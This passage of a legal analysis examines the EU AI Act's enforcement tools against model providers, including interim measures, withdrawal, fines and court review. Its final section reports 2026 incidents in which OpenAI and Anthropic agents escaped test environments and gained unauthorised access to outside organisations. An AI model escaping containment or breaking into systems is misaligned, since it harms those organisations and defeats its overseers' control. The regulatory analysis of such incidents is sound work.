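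Uuk also wanted the regulation to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on sale. The final text does not confirm this, but the Act's definitions largely settle the question. Article 5(3) uses the term "making available", which means any supply of a model, while "placing on the market" means only the first. The article should therefore cover a model that has been on sale for months. It is less clear whether an order could also disable copies that customers already have.

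The Commission's corresponding power in competition law is more limited. It applies only where there is a risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition", as the European Commission (2026) explained in a case about terms that limited third-party AI assistants. Its orders under this power must also have a fixed term, which it can renew. The AI regulation does not require the harm to be irreparable and sets no time limit. Still, the decision on AI assistants was only the second of its kind under a competition regulation from 2003, so the Commission has been reluctant to use such powers even when their legal basis is clear.

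### Does the Commission have this power?

In a 2014 case between the European Parliament and the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice held that an implementing regulation may neither supplement nor amend the law it implements. The implementing regulation discussed here is based on two articles of the AI Act. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires it to set out arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the regulation's own statement of its subject matter omits them too.

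CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had therefore exceeded its powers and should delete Article 5(3). It said the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems. Other laws support its argument. EU lawmakers expressly gave the Commission interim powers in competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, so they could have done the same for general-purpose AI models but did not. Timing is also a problem, because Article 101(6) covers fine proceedings and the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens those proceedings.

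The Commission's best defence is that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it take a model off the market without an evaluation, so Article 5(3) could be read as a procedure for doing this in an emergency. The regulation's preamble gives this reading some support, because it recognises that the Commission can request measures before it opens fine proceedings. The Commission could also cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980. The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them where they were indispensable to its work.

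*Camera Care* gives the Commission only limited support, because the Court added in a 1984 case about Ford that an interim measure must stay within what the Commission could order in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act can end only in a fine, so a sales ban cannot be an interim version of their outcome, though it can be an interim version of a measure under Article 93. Article 5(3) is therefore probably lawful as a way of using Article 93 quickly, but probably not as a separate power.

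Uuk argues for interim measures on policy grounds, citing the precautionary principle and the speed at which a faulty model can harm downstream companies and their users. These are good reasons for having the power, but they do not show that lawmakers granted it.

In an emergency, it would be safer for the Commission to make an ordinary request under Article 93(1)(c) with a very short deadline. Article 94, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Under Article 18, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. Article 18 describes urgency in much the same words as Article 5(3), so the Commission's drafters may have borrowed them. In Article 18, however, those words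 only excuse an authority from hearing the company first.

This also weakens CCIA Europe's complaint that Article 5(3) lacks a right to be heard, since Article 94 applies whether or not the implementing regulation repeats it. The Commission adopted neither part of the association's fallback proposal, which was to write that right into the regulation and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

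A request under Article 93 is also easier to enforce, because the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider for ignoring such a request but not for ignoring an interim measure. The Commission could still fine the provider for the suspected infringement that prompted the interim measure, if it could prove it.

### A model reached over the internet

Withdrawal is easiest when the provider runs the model on its own servers, because it can refuse customers in the EU. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy this way in 2023, after the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it on 30 March to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante cited a leak of user data, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks.

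In April, the authority published a list of the changes it wanted, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The block had lasted about four weeks. People could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, but it still led the company to change its product.

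The Garante acted under data protection law, and its order concerned personal data rather than the model's abilities. Most of the changes it wanted could be made in weeks. A provider that had to remove a dangerous ability might need to retrain the model, which could take much longer.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to apply the order more narrowly (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*), although the order did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*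 that the company called the order disproportionate.

The suspension lasted 19 days. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls after working with Anthropic for two weeks. McCann notes that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access.

An EU withdrawal should be easier to confine than the American one, because a company can estimate a customer's location from an internet or billing address, while citizenship is much harder to check. But the American case shows why an order needs careful drafting, since a provider that cannot separate the customers it covers from the rest may cut off everyone to be safe. The American letter also gave no specific details of the security concern. The Commission has to state the grounds for a measure, which should make it easier for a provider to find a narrower solution.

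### A model built into other companies' products

Withdrawing a model also affects companies that were not part of the case. A hospital's dictation tool, a bank's fraud checker and a shop's chatbot may all depend on the same model, and could stop working on the same day. CCIA Europe cited this risk in arguing against interim measures, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) warned that marketing campaigns could be disrupted.

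The effects depend partly on how a product obtains the model. If it sends each request to the provider's servers, the provider can cut it off at once. If another company runs the model under licence, the provider may have to rely on its contract. The Commission cannot use Article 93 to order that company to stop, since the article covers only providers. Customers can also regain access at different times. Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its own services first, and customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait.

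A withdrawal under the AI Act concerns the model, so it would in principle cover every product built on it. Italy's block of ChatGPT was narrower because the Garante had acted against one service. Microsoft's Bing chatbot remained available in Italy during the block, although it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The Commission could soften the effects with a transition period, or by exempting customers for whom a sudden loss would be dangerous. A hospital might get three months to switch, while new customers would lose access immediately. To help companies prepare, Cornelißen advises developers to build software that lets them change models by altering a setting, and to try out a second supplier in advance. Switching is rarely that simple for a product that depends on one model's particular strengths, but having a weaker substitute is still better than having none.

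### A model whose weights people have downloaded

By the time of a recall, other people may have copied a model's published weights to other websites, retrained them or built them into products, so the recall would be little more than a request to delete files. CCIA Europe is right that interim measures "could be technically unworkable" for models with published weights.

Italy's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the problem. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By then, its app had disappeared from the Italian app stores of Apple and Google. On 30 January, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

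The Garante's order did not affect the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which people in Italy could still download from Hugging Face. Microsoft had started offering R1 on its own cloud service the day before the order. The order could still have served the Garante's purpose, since a copy on someone's own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. If the concern had been that R1 could help people make weapons, the order would have achieved almost nothing.

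DeepSeek's reply also illustrates how little leverage a regulator may have over a company with no office or assets in Europe. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that foreign developers of open models face no meaningful consequences for ignoring EU regulators, and that regulators cannot verify what those developers declare. The claim about verification is too strong, since anyone can test a model whose weights are public. The argument about consequences is more convincing, although a company that wants European customers could still lose them.

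A withdrawal could reduce casual use if large hosting platforms removed the model, but their cooperation would be mostly voluntary. As with mitigation, the best time to act is before release. The AI Office may learn of a problem in time from the Model Report that a Code signatory must submit, but it would have to read the report quickly because the Code does not require the provider to wait for the Office's approval.

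### A model used only inside the company

The Commission has little to withdraw if only the developer's own researchers use a model, since nobody is supplying it on the market.

This may change once the company puts the model into practical use. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also counts as placing a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting into service to include a company's "own use in the Union". For a systemic-risk model, such use counts even if it is for an internal process that is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights.

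A developer that used an unreleased systemic-risk model to process invoices at its Paris office might have placed it on the EU market, and the Commission could request that the developer stop. A European withdrawal would not affect the company's use of the same model to write code at its California headquarters. To stop that use, the Commission would need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities.

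### Harm to users and harm prevented

How much harm a withdrawal prevents depends on whether the harm comes from use inside the EU. If a model gives harmful advice to European teenagers, cutting off supply in Europe addresses most of the problem. If it helps criminals attack European hospitals, the attackers can be anywhere. Those outside the EU would keep their access, while European security teams would lose a tool they could use to find their own weaknesses first. In that case, a restriction that let vetted defenders keep using the model would be better than a full withdrawal. A fix that the provider applied worldwide would be better still, and the threat of losing the European market might persuade it to make one.

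The available alternatives matter just as much. If several equally capable models with equally weak safeguards are on sale, both legitimate users and criminals can switch and lose little. Withdrawal works best when the alternatives are about as useful and clearly safer. Withdrawing a model that is far ahead of its competitors may prevent the most harm, but its users will also lose the most. The Commission would need good estimates of both the harm prevented and the loss to users, so its evaluation should measure what a model can do and compare it with its competitors.

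Restricting a model by mistake is easier to correct than allowing the release of its weights by mistake. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks and Fable 5 after 19 days. Their users lost time and money, and some companies that depended on them may have lost customers, but the authorities could reverse their decisions. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, which is a strong argument for a short, clearly limited restriction when the AI Office has serious evidence against an open model that is about to be released. It is a much weaker argument for withdrawing a model that runs on its provider's servers, because the provider can still add safeguards or close individual accounts.

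## Fines, the right to be heard and court review

At every formal step, the Commission depends on the provider to act, whether by handing over documents, opening a model to testers or taking it off the market. Fines give the provider a reason to comply. The Commission can impose one at any step without trying its other powers first.

Article 101, in the European Commission's current text, allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently:

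- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, for example by releasing a systemic-risk model without testing it;
- ignores an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation;
- ignores a measure requested under Article 93.

The first ground does not depend on any earlier step. If a company never published its training summary, the Commission could fine it without first sending a request for information. It could also fine the company for the months without a summary and use Article 93 to request that it publish one.

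The same maximum fine applies to all four grounds, which is unusual. Competition law caps fines for breaking its main rules at 10% of turnover, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, caps them at 6%, but both cap fines for false or missing information at 1%. Under those laws, a company may therefore save money by withholding evidence of a serious breach. Under the AI Act, withholding it can bring as large a fine as the breach itself, although a company that refuses an evaluation still cannot be required to take mitigation measures.

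### How high a fine can go

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, however small, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
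| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, limits fines on small firms to the lower of its two figures. Article 101 has no such rule, but fines must still be proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to pay anything near €15 million for submitting a document late.

The maximum fine for a large group depends on whose turnover counts. It is €30 million if the provider is a subsidiary with a turnover of €1 billion, but €9 billion if the provider is the whole group, with a turnover of €300 billion. A dispute over the Commission's DSA fine on the social network X raises the same question. According to the official notice of *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission wrongly treated it, two related companies and Elon Musk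 as a single economic entity. The AI Act has its own definition of a provider, so a ruling would not settle the question for AI models, but it would show how the EU courts approach it.

The maximum fine can also rise while a case is under way. In competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision. If the same applies here, a provider whose turnover doubles every year would face a maximum four times as high after a two-year case.

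When setting a fine within the maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify how commitments affect the amount, but a provider that kept them would presumably pay less.

### A provider that keeps refusing

Article 101 mentions a "fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment grows for every day a company continues to disobey. The implementing regulation also mentions these payments in its rules on time limits, but neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them or sets a daily rate.

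The article's mention of periodic penalties is probably left over from drafting. Its next sentence lacks a verb ("The Commission shall also into account commitments"), so nobody seems to have edited the paragraph carefully. EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and lawmakers have provided one elsewhere. The DSA allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and the AI Office can use them for the AI systems it oversees. A court would probably strike down a periodic penalty against a model provider.

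The AI Act's lack of a daily penalty matters most when a provider would rather pay a fine than comply. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion refuses access to a model, and the Commission fines it €200 million. Under the DSA's daily rate, further refusal could cost up to €2.7 million a day, or about €1 billion a year. Under the AI Act, the provider would owe nothing more until the Commission completed another case. The Commission would probably have to issue a new access decision, wait for the new deadline to pass and repeat the whole procedure.

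The Commission can also use the Digital Services Act's penalties against OpenAI for problems with ChatGPT as a search service. According to its list of supervised services, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law on 31 August 2026. It cannot use those penalties to enforce a duty that exists only in the AI Act, such as protecting model weights against theft.

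### From opening a case to closing it

The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out the procedure for fines. The Commission may open proceedings over any conduct listed in Article 101. The regulation sets no standard of evidence for doing so and does not require a public announcement. The Commission can request information, evaluate the model and request measures before it opens proceedings, so this step mainly serves to notify the provider that a fine is possible.

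Next, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, but it has no deadline for doing so. The provider has at least 21 days to respond. The draft allowed at least 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The provider can ask for an extension, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The response can be no longer than 50 pages, excluding annexes that only supply evidence. At the permitted 4,700 characters a page, that is nearly 40,000 words, so time is likely to be a bigger problem than space. A Chinese developer, for instance, would also have to translate its supporting documents into an official EU language. The regulation provides only for a written response, whereas companies in competition cases can ask for an oral hearing.

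The provider can ask to see the Commission's file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document cited in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Normally, only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can see the rest of the file without redactions. They may not pass on what they read, even to the provider. Within a week, they can ask the Commission to give the provider a redacted version of a particular document.

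These rules protect downstream companies that complained and competitors whose documents are in the file, but they also make it harder to check an evaluation. The provider's engineers, who know the model best, may see only a redacted report, and the outside experts who can read the full test records may never have worked with the model. The Commission has a good reason to withhold some details, because a provider that saw every test prompt could train its next model to pass those tests. The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, so a provider may never see the panel's discussions about it.

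If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. Where a downstream company's complaint led to the case, that company can comment first. The Commission can reopen a closed case, including when:

- the measures it requested prove ineffective;
- the provider breaks a binding commitment;
- the provider or someone else gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
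- the systemic risks of the model change significantly.

It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider directly for breaking a commitment. Its power to reopen the original case partly compensates for this, because it can then fine the provider for the original infringement if it can prove that the infringement occurred. A provider therefore cannot treat a closed case as permanently settled.

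Information requests, dialogue invitations, access requests and the opening of proceedings all restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to the ten-year limit. For a continuing infringement, the period starts only when the infringement ends. If a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would normally have until October 2031 to impose a fine. Opening proceedings in June 2030 would extend the deadline to June 2035, and later restarts could not extend it past October 2036.

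Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and any attempt to enforce payment restarts that period. The Commission can collect fairly easily from a company with European customers and bank accounts. It would need help from a foreign court to collect from a developer with no assets in the EU, and that court might refuse to enforce a public penalty.

### The right to be heard before other measures

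Fines have the most detailed procedure, but a withdrawal could cost a provider much more. If a model earns a quarter of a company's revenue in the EU, losing it for a year could easily cost more than a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. For withdrawal and other measures under Article 93, the provider must rely mainly on the hearing rights that Article 94 takes from Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation.

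| | Before a fine | Before a measure under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to respond | 21 days | 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Form of response | Writing, up to 50 pages | Not specified |
| Access to the file | Detailed rules | No specific rules |

Under Article 18, the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company without delay what legal remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. If the authority takes an urgent measure without first hearing the company, it must also review the measure promptly afterwards. "Promptly" has no fixed meaning, so a provider's model could be off the market for weeks before the Commission finishes its review.

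Even without specific rules, a provider has access to the evidence, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality. But the provider and the Commission would have to work out the details of that access during the case, perhaps within the same ten working days.

It is less clear whether the Commission must also hear a provider before demanding access to its model. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", and the Commission demands access by decision. A literal reading would give the provider ten working days to comment before every access decision, which is time it could use to prepare the model for the tests. The Commission could argue that Article 94 applies the borrowed rules only with the necessary changes, and that they were not written for decisions to gather evidence. Until a court rules on this, it is safer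 to give the provider a hearing unless the matter is urgent.

### What the EU courts can do

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all decisions the Commission takes under the Act, according to Recital 169 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A provider normally has two months to bring an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts. Either side can then appeal to the higher court within two months and ten days, but only on points of law, according to a press note from the institution.

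A provider can probably challenge an Article 93 request in this way too, even though the Act does not call it a decision. The EU courts look at a measure's effects, and a request that exposes a company to a fine changes the company's legal position.

The courts have more power over fines than over other measures. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that sues takes a small risk of ending up worse off. They can annul an order to withdraw a model, but they cannot replace it with a different order, such as one requiring a better filter. The Commission would then have to decide again.

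Judges usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. They are stricter about procedure and legal basis. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees under the DSA, because the Commission had put the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. An AI provider might therefore have a better chance of winning if it challenges a missing consultation or undisclosed evidence than if it disputes that its model is dangerous.

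Going to court does not suspend the Commission's decision. The provider has to ask for a suspension separately and show that it has a plausible case, that the matter is urgent and that its interests outweigh the public's. To show urgency, it must prove that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Lost money rarely counts, because the company can recover it later. In February 2024, the court's president refused to suspend the designation of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under the Digital Markets Act because the company had not shown urgency. The court gave its judgment that July, eight months after ByteDance sued, which is fast for the court.

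The court is unlikely to suspend a fine, and in competition cases companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. A small company whose only model the Commission had withdrawn would have a stronger case for suspension, since it might go bankrupt before the judgment. But the court would weigh that against the danger to the public, and would probably leave the withdrawal in place if the Commission had good evidence of a serious risk.

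### How long a case might take

The Commission has not publicly fined a model provider under the AI Act, so the best guide to timing is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under that law too, the Commission opens proceedings, sends preliminary findings, gives the company access to the file and considers its written response. The dates below come from the European Commission's list.

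| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |

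If the Commission opened a case in December 2026 and it took as long as the three that ended in fines, it would end between July 2028 and April 2029. Those dates may be too early, because the table leaves out ongoing cases. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued new preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

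Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the X case took almost two years, even though the fine covered only three breaches of transparency and design rules. One breach concerned X's blue checkmark, which the Commission found misleading. Anyone can inspect a checkmark, whereas a dispute over whether a provider tested its model adequately would need expert evidence and might first require an evaluation.

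Temu is a closer parallel, because the Commission fined it for assessing systemic risks poorly. The evidence included test purchases of chargers and baby toys, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case took 19 months, even though laboratories have long had standard tests for these products. Few comparable standards exist for testing a frontier model.

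Simpler AI Act cases could move faster. To fine a provider for ignoring an information request, the Commission mainly has to show that it sent the request and received no answer in time. It fined Eurofield for an incomplete answer in a competition case within about a year of opening the investigation, though the company had admitted liability. The AI Act also requires less consultation before a fine than the DSA does, since the Commission only has to inform the AI Board of fines "as appropriate".

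Enforcement can continue after a fine in all of these cases. Under the DSA, the Commission can require a company to submit a plan for fixing the problem. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that AliExpress, which called its fine disproportionate, had three months to submit its plan. The Commission accepted X's plan seven months after fining the company. Article 101 of the AI Act has no equivalent, so the Commission would have to request the remedy separately under Article 93.

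Litigation can add years to the process. On 16 February 2026, X's companies and Musk brought three actions over the fine. The heise online article *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* describes them as the first such challenge under the DSA. X.AI Holdings argues, among other things, that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed, refused full access to the file and failed to account for the novelty of the alleged infringement. The first provider to receive an AI Act fine could make similar arguments, so the judgment should show the Commission which parts of its procedure are vulnerable to challenge.

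The TikTok Lite case shows that a company may act much faster when it has little to lose. TikTok Lite, a version of the app that was new in France and Spain, rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without submitting a required risk assessment, so the apparent breach was easy to identify. On the day it opened proceedings, the Commission warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok voluntarily suspended it two days later and eventually withdrew it permanently, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

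The Commission could not use quite the same sequence against a model provider, because it loses the power to order interim measures once it opens fine proceedings. It would have to threaten those measures before opening proceedings, or rely on Article 93. A provider might well give up a new feature in the EU under that pressure, but it would have far more reason to fight for its main model. Even under the DSA, 105 days is unusually short for a commitments case. The Commission accepted AliExpress's binding commitments 15 months after opening proceedings, and on the same day it issued the preliminary findings that led to the fine.

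## The first case: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and reached outside organisations. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for instance by running software or using the internet. Constantin reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. By 6 December, the Commission was known to have used only one of its formal powers against the two companies, the information request.

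### Talks and a warning, July to September

Both companies were already in contact with the Commission when its powers began on 2 August. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official did not rule out a more formal follow-up. Both companies had also signed the Code of Practice, as Soares notes, so the Commission had reason to start with dialogue.

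It is unclear whether the two companies received the general round of information requests in late August. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), lists both among the recipients but notes that the Commission published no full list. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, which makes OpenAI and Anthropic less likely recipients.

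On 11 September, the day researchers revealed the RubyGems incident, a journalist asked the Commission whether the AI Act gave it any way to respond to such incidents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could evaluate models and require mitigation, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

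Regnier was describing the Commission's powers in answer to a question and announced no plan to use them, so Cornelißen's headline is a little strong in calling this a threat of a recall. But Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents.

By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its results could help the AI Office decide what to examine, but they do not replace the office's own evaluation.

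### What the Commission asked in October

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in opening remarks to the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

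In an interview with Reuters that day, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen said she was assessing the companies' answers. She rejected complaints from some technology companies that the Act was already out of date, arguing that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring.

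On 14 October, she told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She said the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the rules. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents, after the AI Office decided that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

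Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen disclosed those requests in Dublin. But Constantin points out that she did not name the companies there, and the three topics she listed match the general round in August. The news about OpenAI and Anthropic came from Euronews.

The Commission confirmed the requests to the two companies in November. In its account of the scientific panel's meeting on 23 November, the European Commission wrote that the panel had contributed questions to them since its October meeting. The companies had to answer three main questions:

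- in which instances models had breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

The Commission's first question covers every instance. Outsiders had discovered some of OpenAI's incidents, and it is disputed whether providers had to report all of them. A company that negligently leaves out an escape now risks a fine for an incomplete answer, even if it had no duty to report the escape at the time.

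A November report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised by Uuk, describes a request for additional information with almost the same questions. The request has one new question, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company that cannot monitor an agent may notice an escape too late to stop it.

### When the requests went out

Reports give at least three dates for the requests, partly because they describe different requests. Huxiu's summary says the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies on 29 August. But according to the article itself, Virkkunen confirmed the requests that day, and other reports had already described them by 26 August. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits those earlier reports better.

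The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic the requests about the incidents in October, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Euronews' report means that at least the first request had gone out by 14 October.

It is less clear whether the Commission sent a second set of requests in November. Rapporteur's phrase "additional information" suggests that it did, as does the little time the panel would have had to contribute questions between 9 and 14 October. But Bloomberg's sources say the October requests already asked whether the breaches had hit organisations in the EU, so Rapporteur may have been describing those same requests. Either way, the Commission had not moved beyond Article 91.

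### Why the requests are not proceedings

Several outlets described the requests as more than requests for information. Punto Informatico's Italian headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, translates as the Commission "starts an investigation". The German technology site Golem went further and wrote of "official proceedings", judging by the URL of its article, which is linked in ai-monitor's *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic* (2026).

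"Investigation" is defensible in the everyday sense, because the Commission is trying to find out what happened. "Official proceedings" is wrong, because opening proceedings is a separate formal step that the Commission had not taken. The Future of Life Institute lists that step among the matters that the Commission's implementing regulation covers. Dunya News' report also overstates the maximum fine, as 7% of turnover instead of 3%.

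Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Both statements can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they are still assessing the replies.

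### Does the Act cover a model under test?

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will probably first argue that the Act did not apply to their tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development involving AI systems or models before they go on the market.

Zhang Ying's commentary in Huxiu reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions, which exclude pre-release research models and make a company a provider only when it places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting do not apply to a model that has never been released.

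Stanciuc reports that legal experts made the same objection in October because both companies' incidents happened during tests. The objection matters most for OpenAI, which attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model.

Virkkunen takes the opposite view. She told Reuters that the Act covers the entire lifecycle of AI models. Bloomberg's sources were more specific, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

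The Act's text gives this view some support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. If no duty could apply before release, the word "development" would add little. A provider can also be required to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model while still training it, so at least one rule in Chapter V applies before a model is on the market.

The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply because the agents reached real companies. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that term for planned, temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An accidental escape does not fit that description well, and a court would probably not read the term that broadly.

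The outcome could depend on when the model was released, because the exemption covers only activity before release. It would not protect the test of a model that was already on sale. A model that escaped during development and went on sale later is a harder case. The Commission could argue that once the model was on the market, its provider had to take the escape into account when assessing the model's risks. The provider could reply that this duty applies only from release and does not make an earlier test unlawful.

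The companies have the better argument when a research model never goes on sale, because the exemption expressly mentions testing. A court is unlikely to base a fine on a broad reading of one word in Article 55 when a more specific provision seems to exclude the conduct. But a company might release a slightly altered version of that model under another name. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, though not binding, treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the original model's lifecycle, which would make it harder for the company to call the internal version a separate model.

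None of this casts much doubt on the information requests themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both have powerful models on the EU market, and the Commission can reasonably ask about escapes to judge whether the companies assess and secure those models properly.

Even if the exemption applies, the companies' tests must comply with other EU law. Zhang notes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. She also finds that some American states have begun to take development itself into account. California's frontier AI law counts the computation used for retraining, and an Illinois law lists development among its triggers, though the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

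### What the Commission can do next

Several steps are open to the Commission now, but each has its own difficulty in this case.

| Next step | What it still needs | Main difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Further information requests | Nothing | The Commission depends on the companies' candour |
| Evaluation | Consultation of the AI Board | The model that escaped may be outside the Act |
| Binding commitment | A structured dialogue and an offer from the company | The company has to be willing |
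| Required mitigation | An evaluation that raises serious concern | No evaluation has become public |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Evidence that it is necessary and proportionate | Internal tests would continue |
| Interim measures | Urgency and an apparent infringement | The option ends when fine proceedings open |
| Fine | Proceedings, preliminary findings and time for a reply | The incidents happened before the power to fine began |

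Evaluating a model on the market seems the most useful next step. The AI Office could test whether the released models tend to break out of restricted environments, and would not have to settle the dispute over internal research first. Before the evaluation, it would have to consult the AI Board, which met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk. If the AI Office has not consulted the Board yet and does not want to wait until March, it would have to hold the consultation in writing or at an extra meeting.

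A binding commitment might achieve more than an order. The Commission may be unable to dictate how a company contains a research model in California, but a company that wanted to avoid fine proceedings could offer to apply the same containment rules to its internal tests as to models on the market. The offer would have to address the systemic risk of a model that the Act covers, so some of the dispute over scope would remain.

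Withdrawal would be a poor fit for the known facts because it would take a released model away from European customers but would not stop the company from testing the next one.

The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for the break-ins that prompted the requests. They already had their duties under Chapter V when the break-ins took place, but Article 101, which allows the fines, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence, and the EU courts follow the same principle for competition fines.

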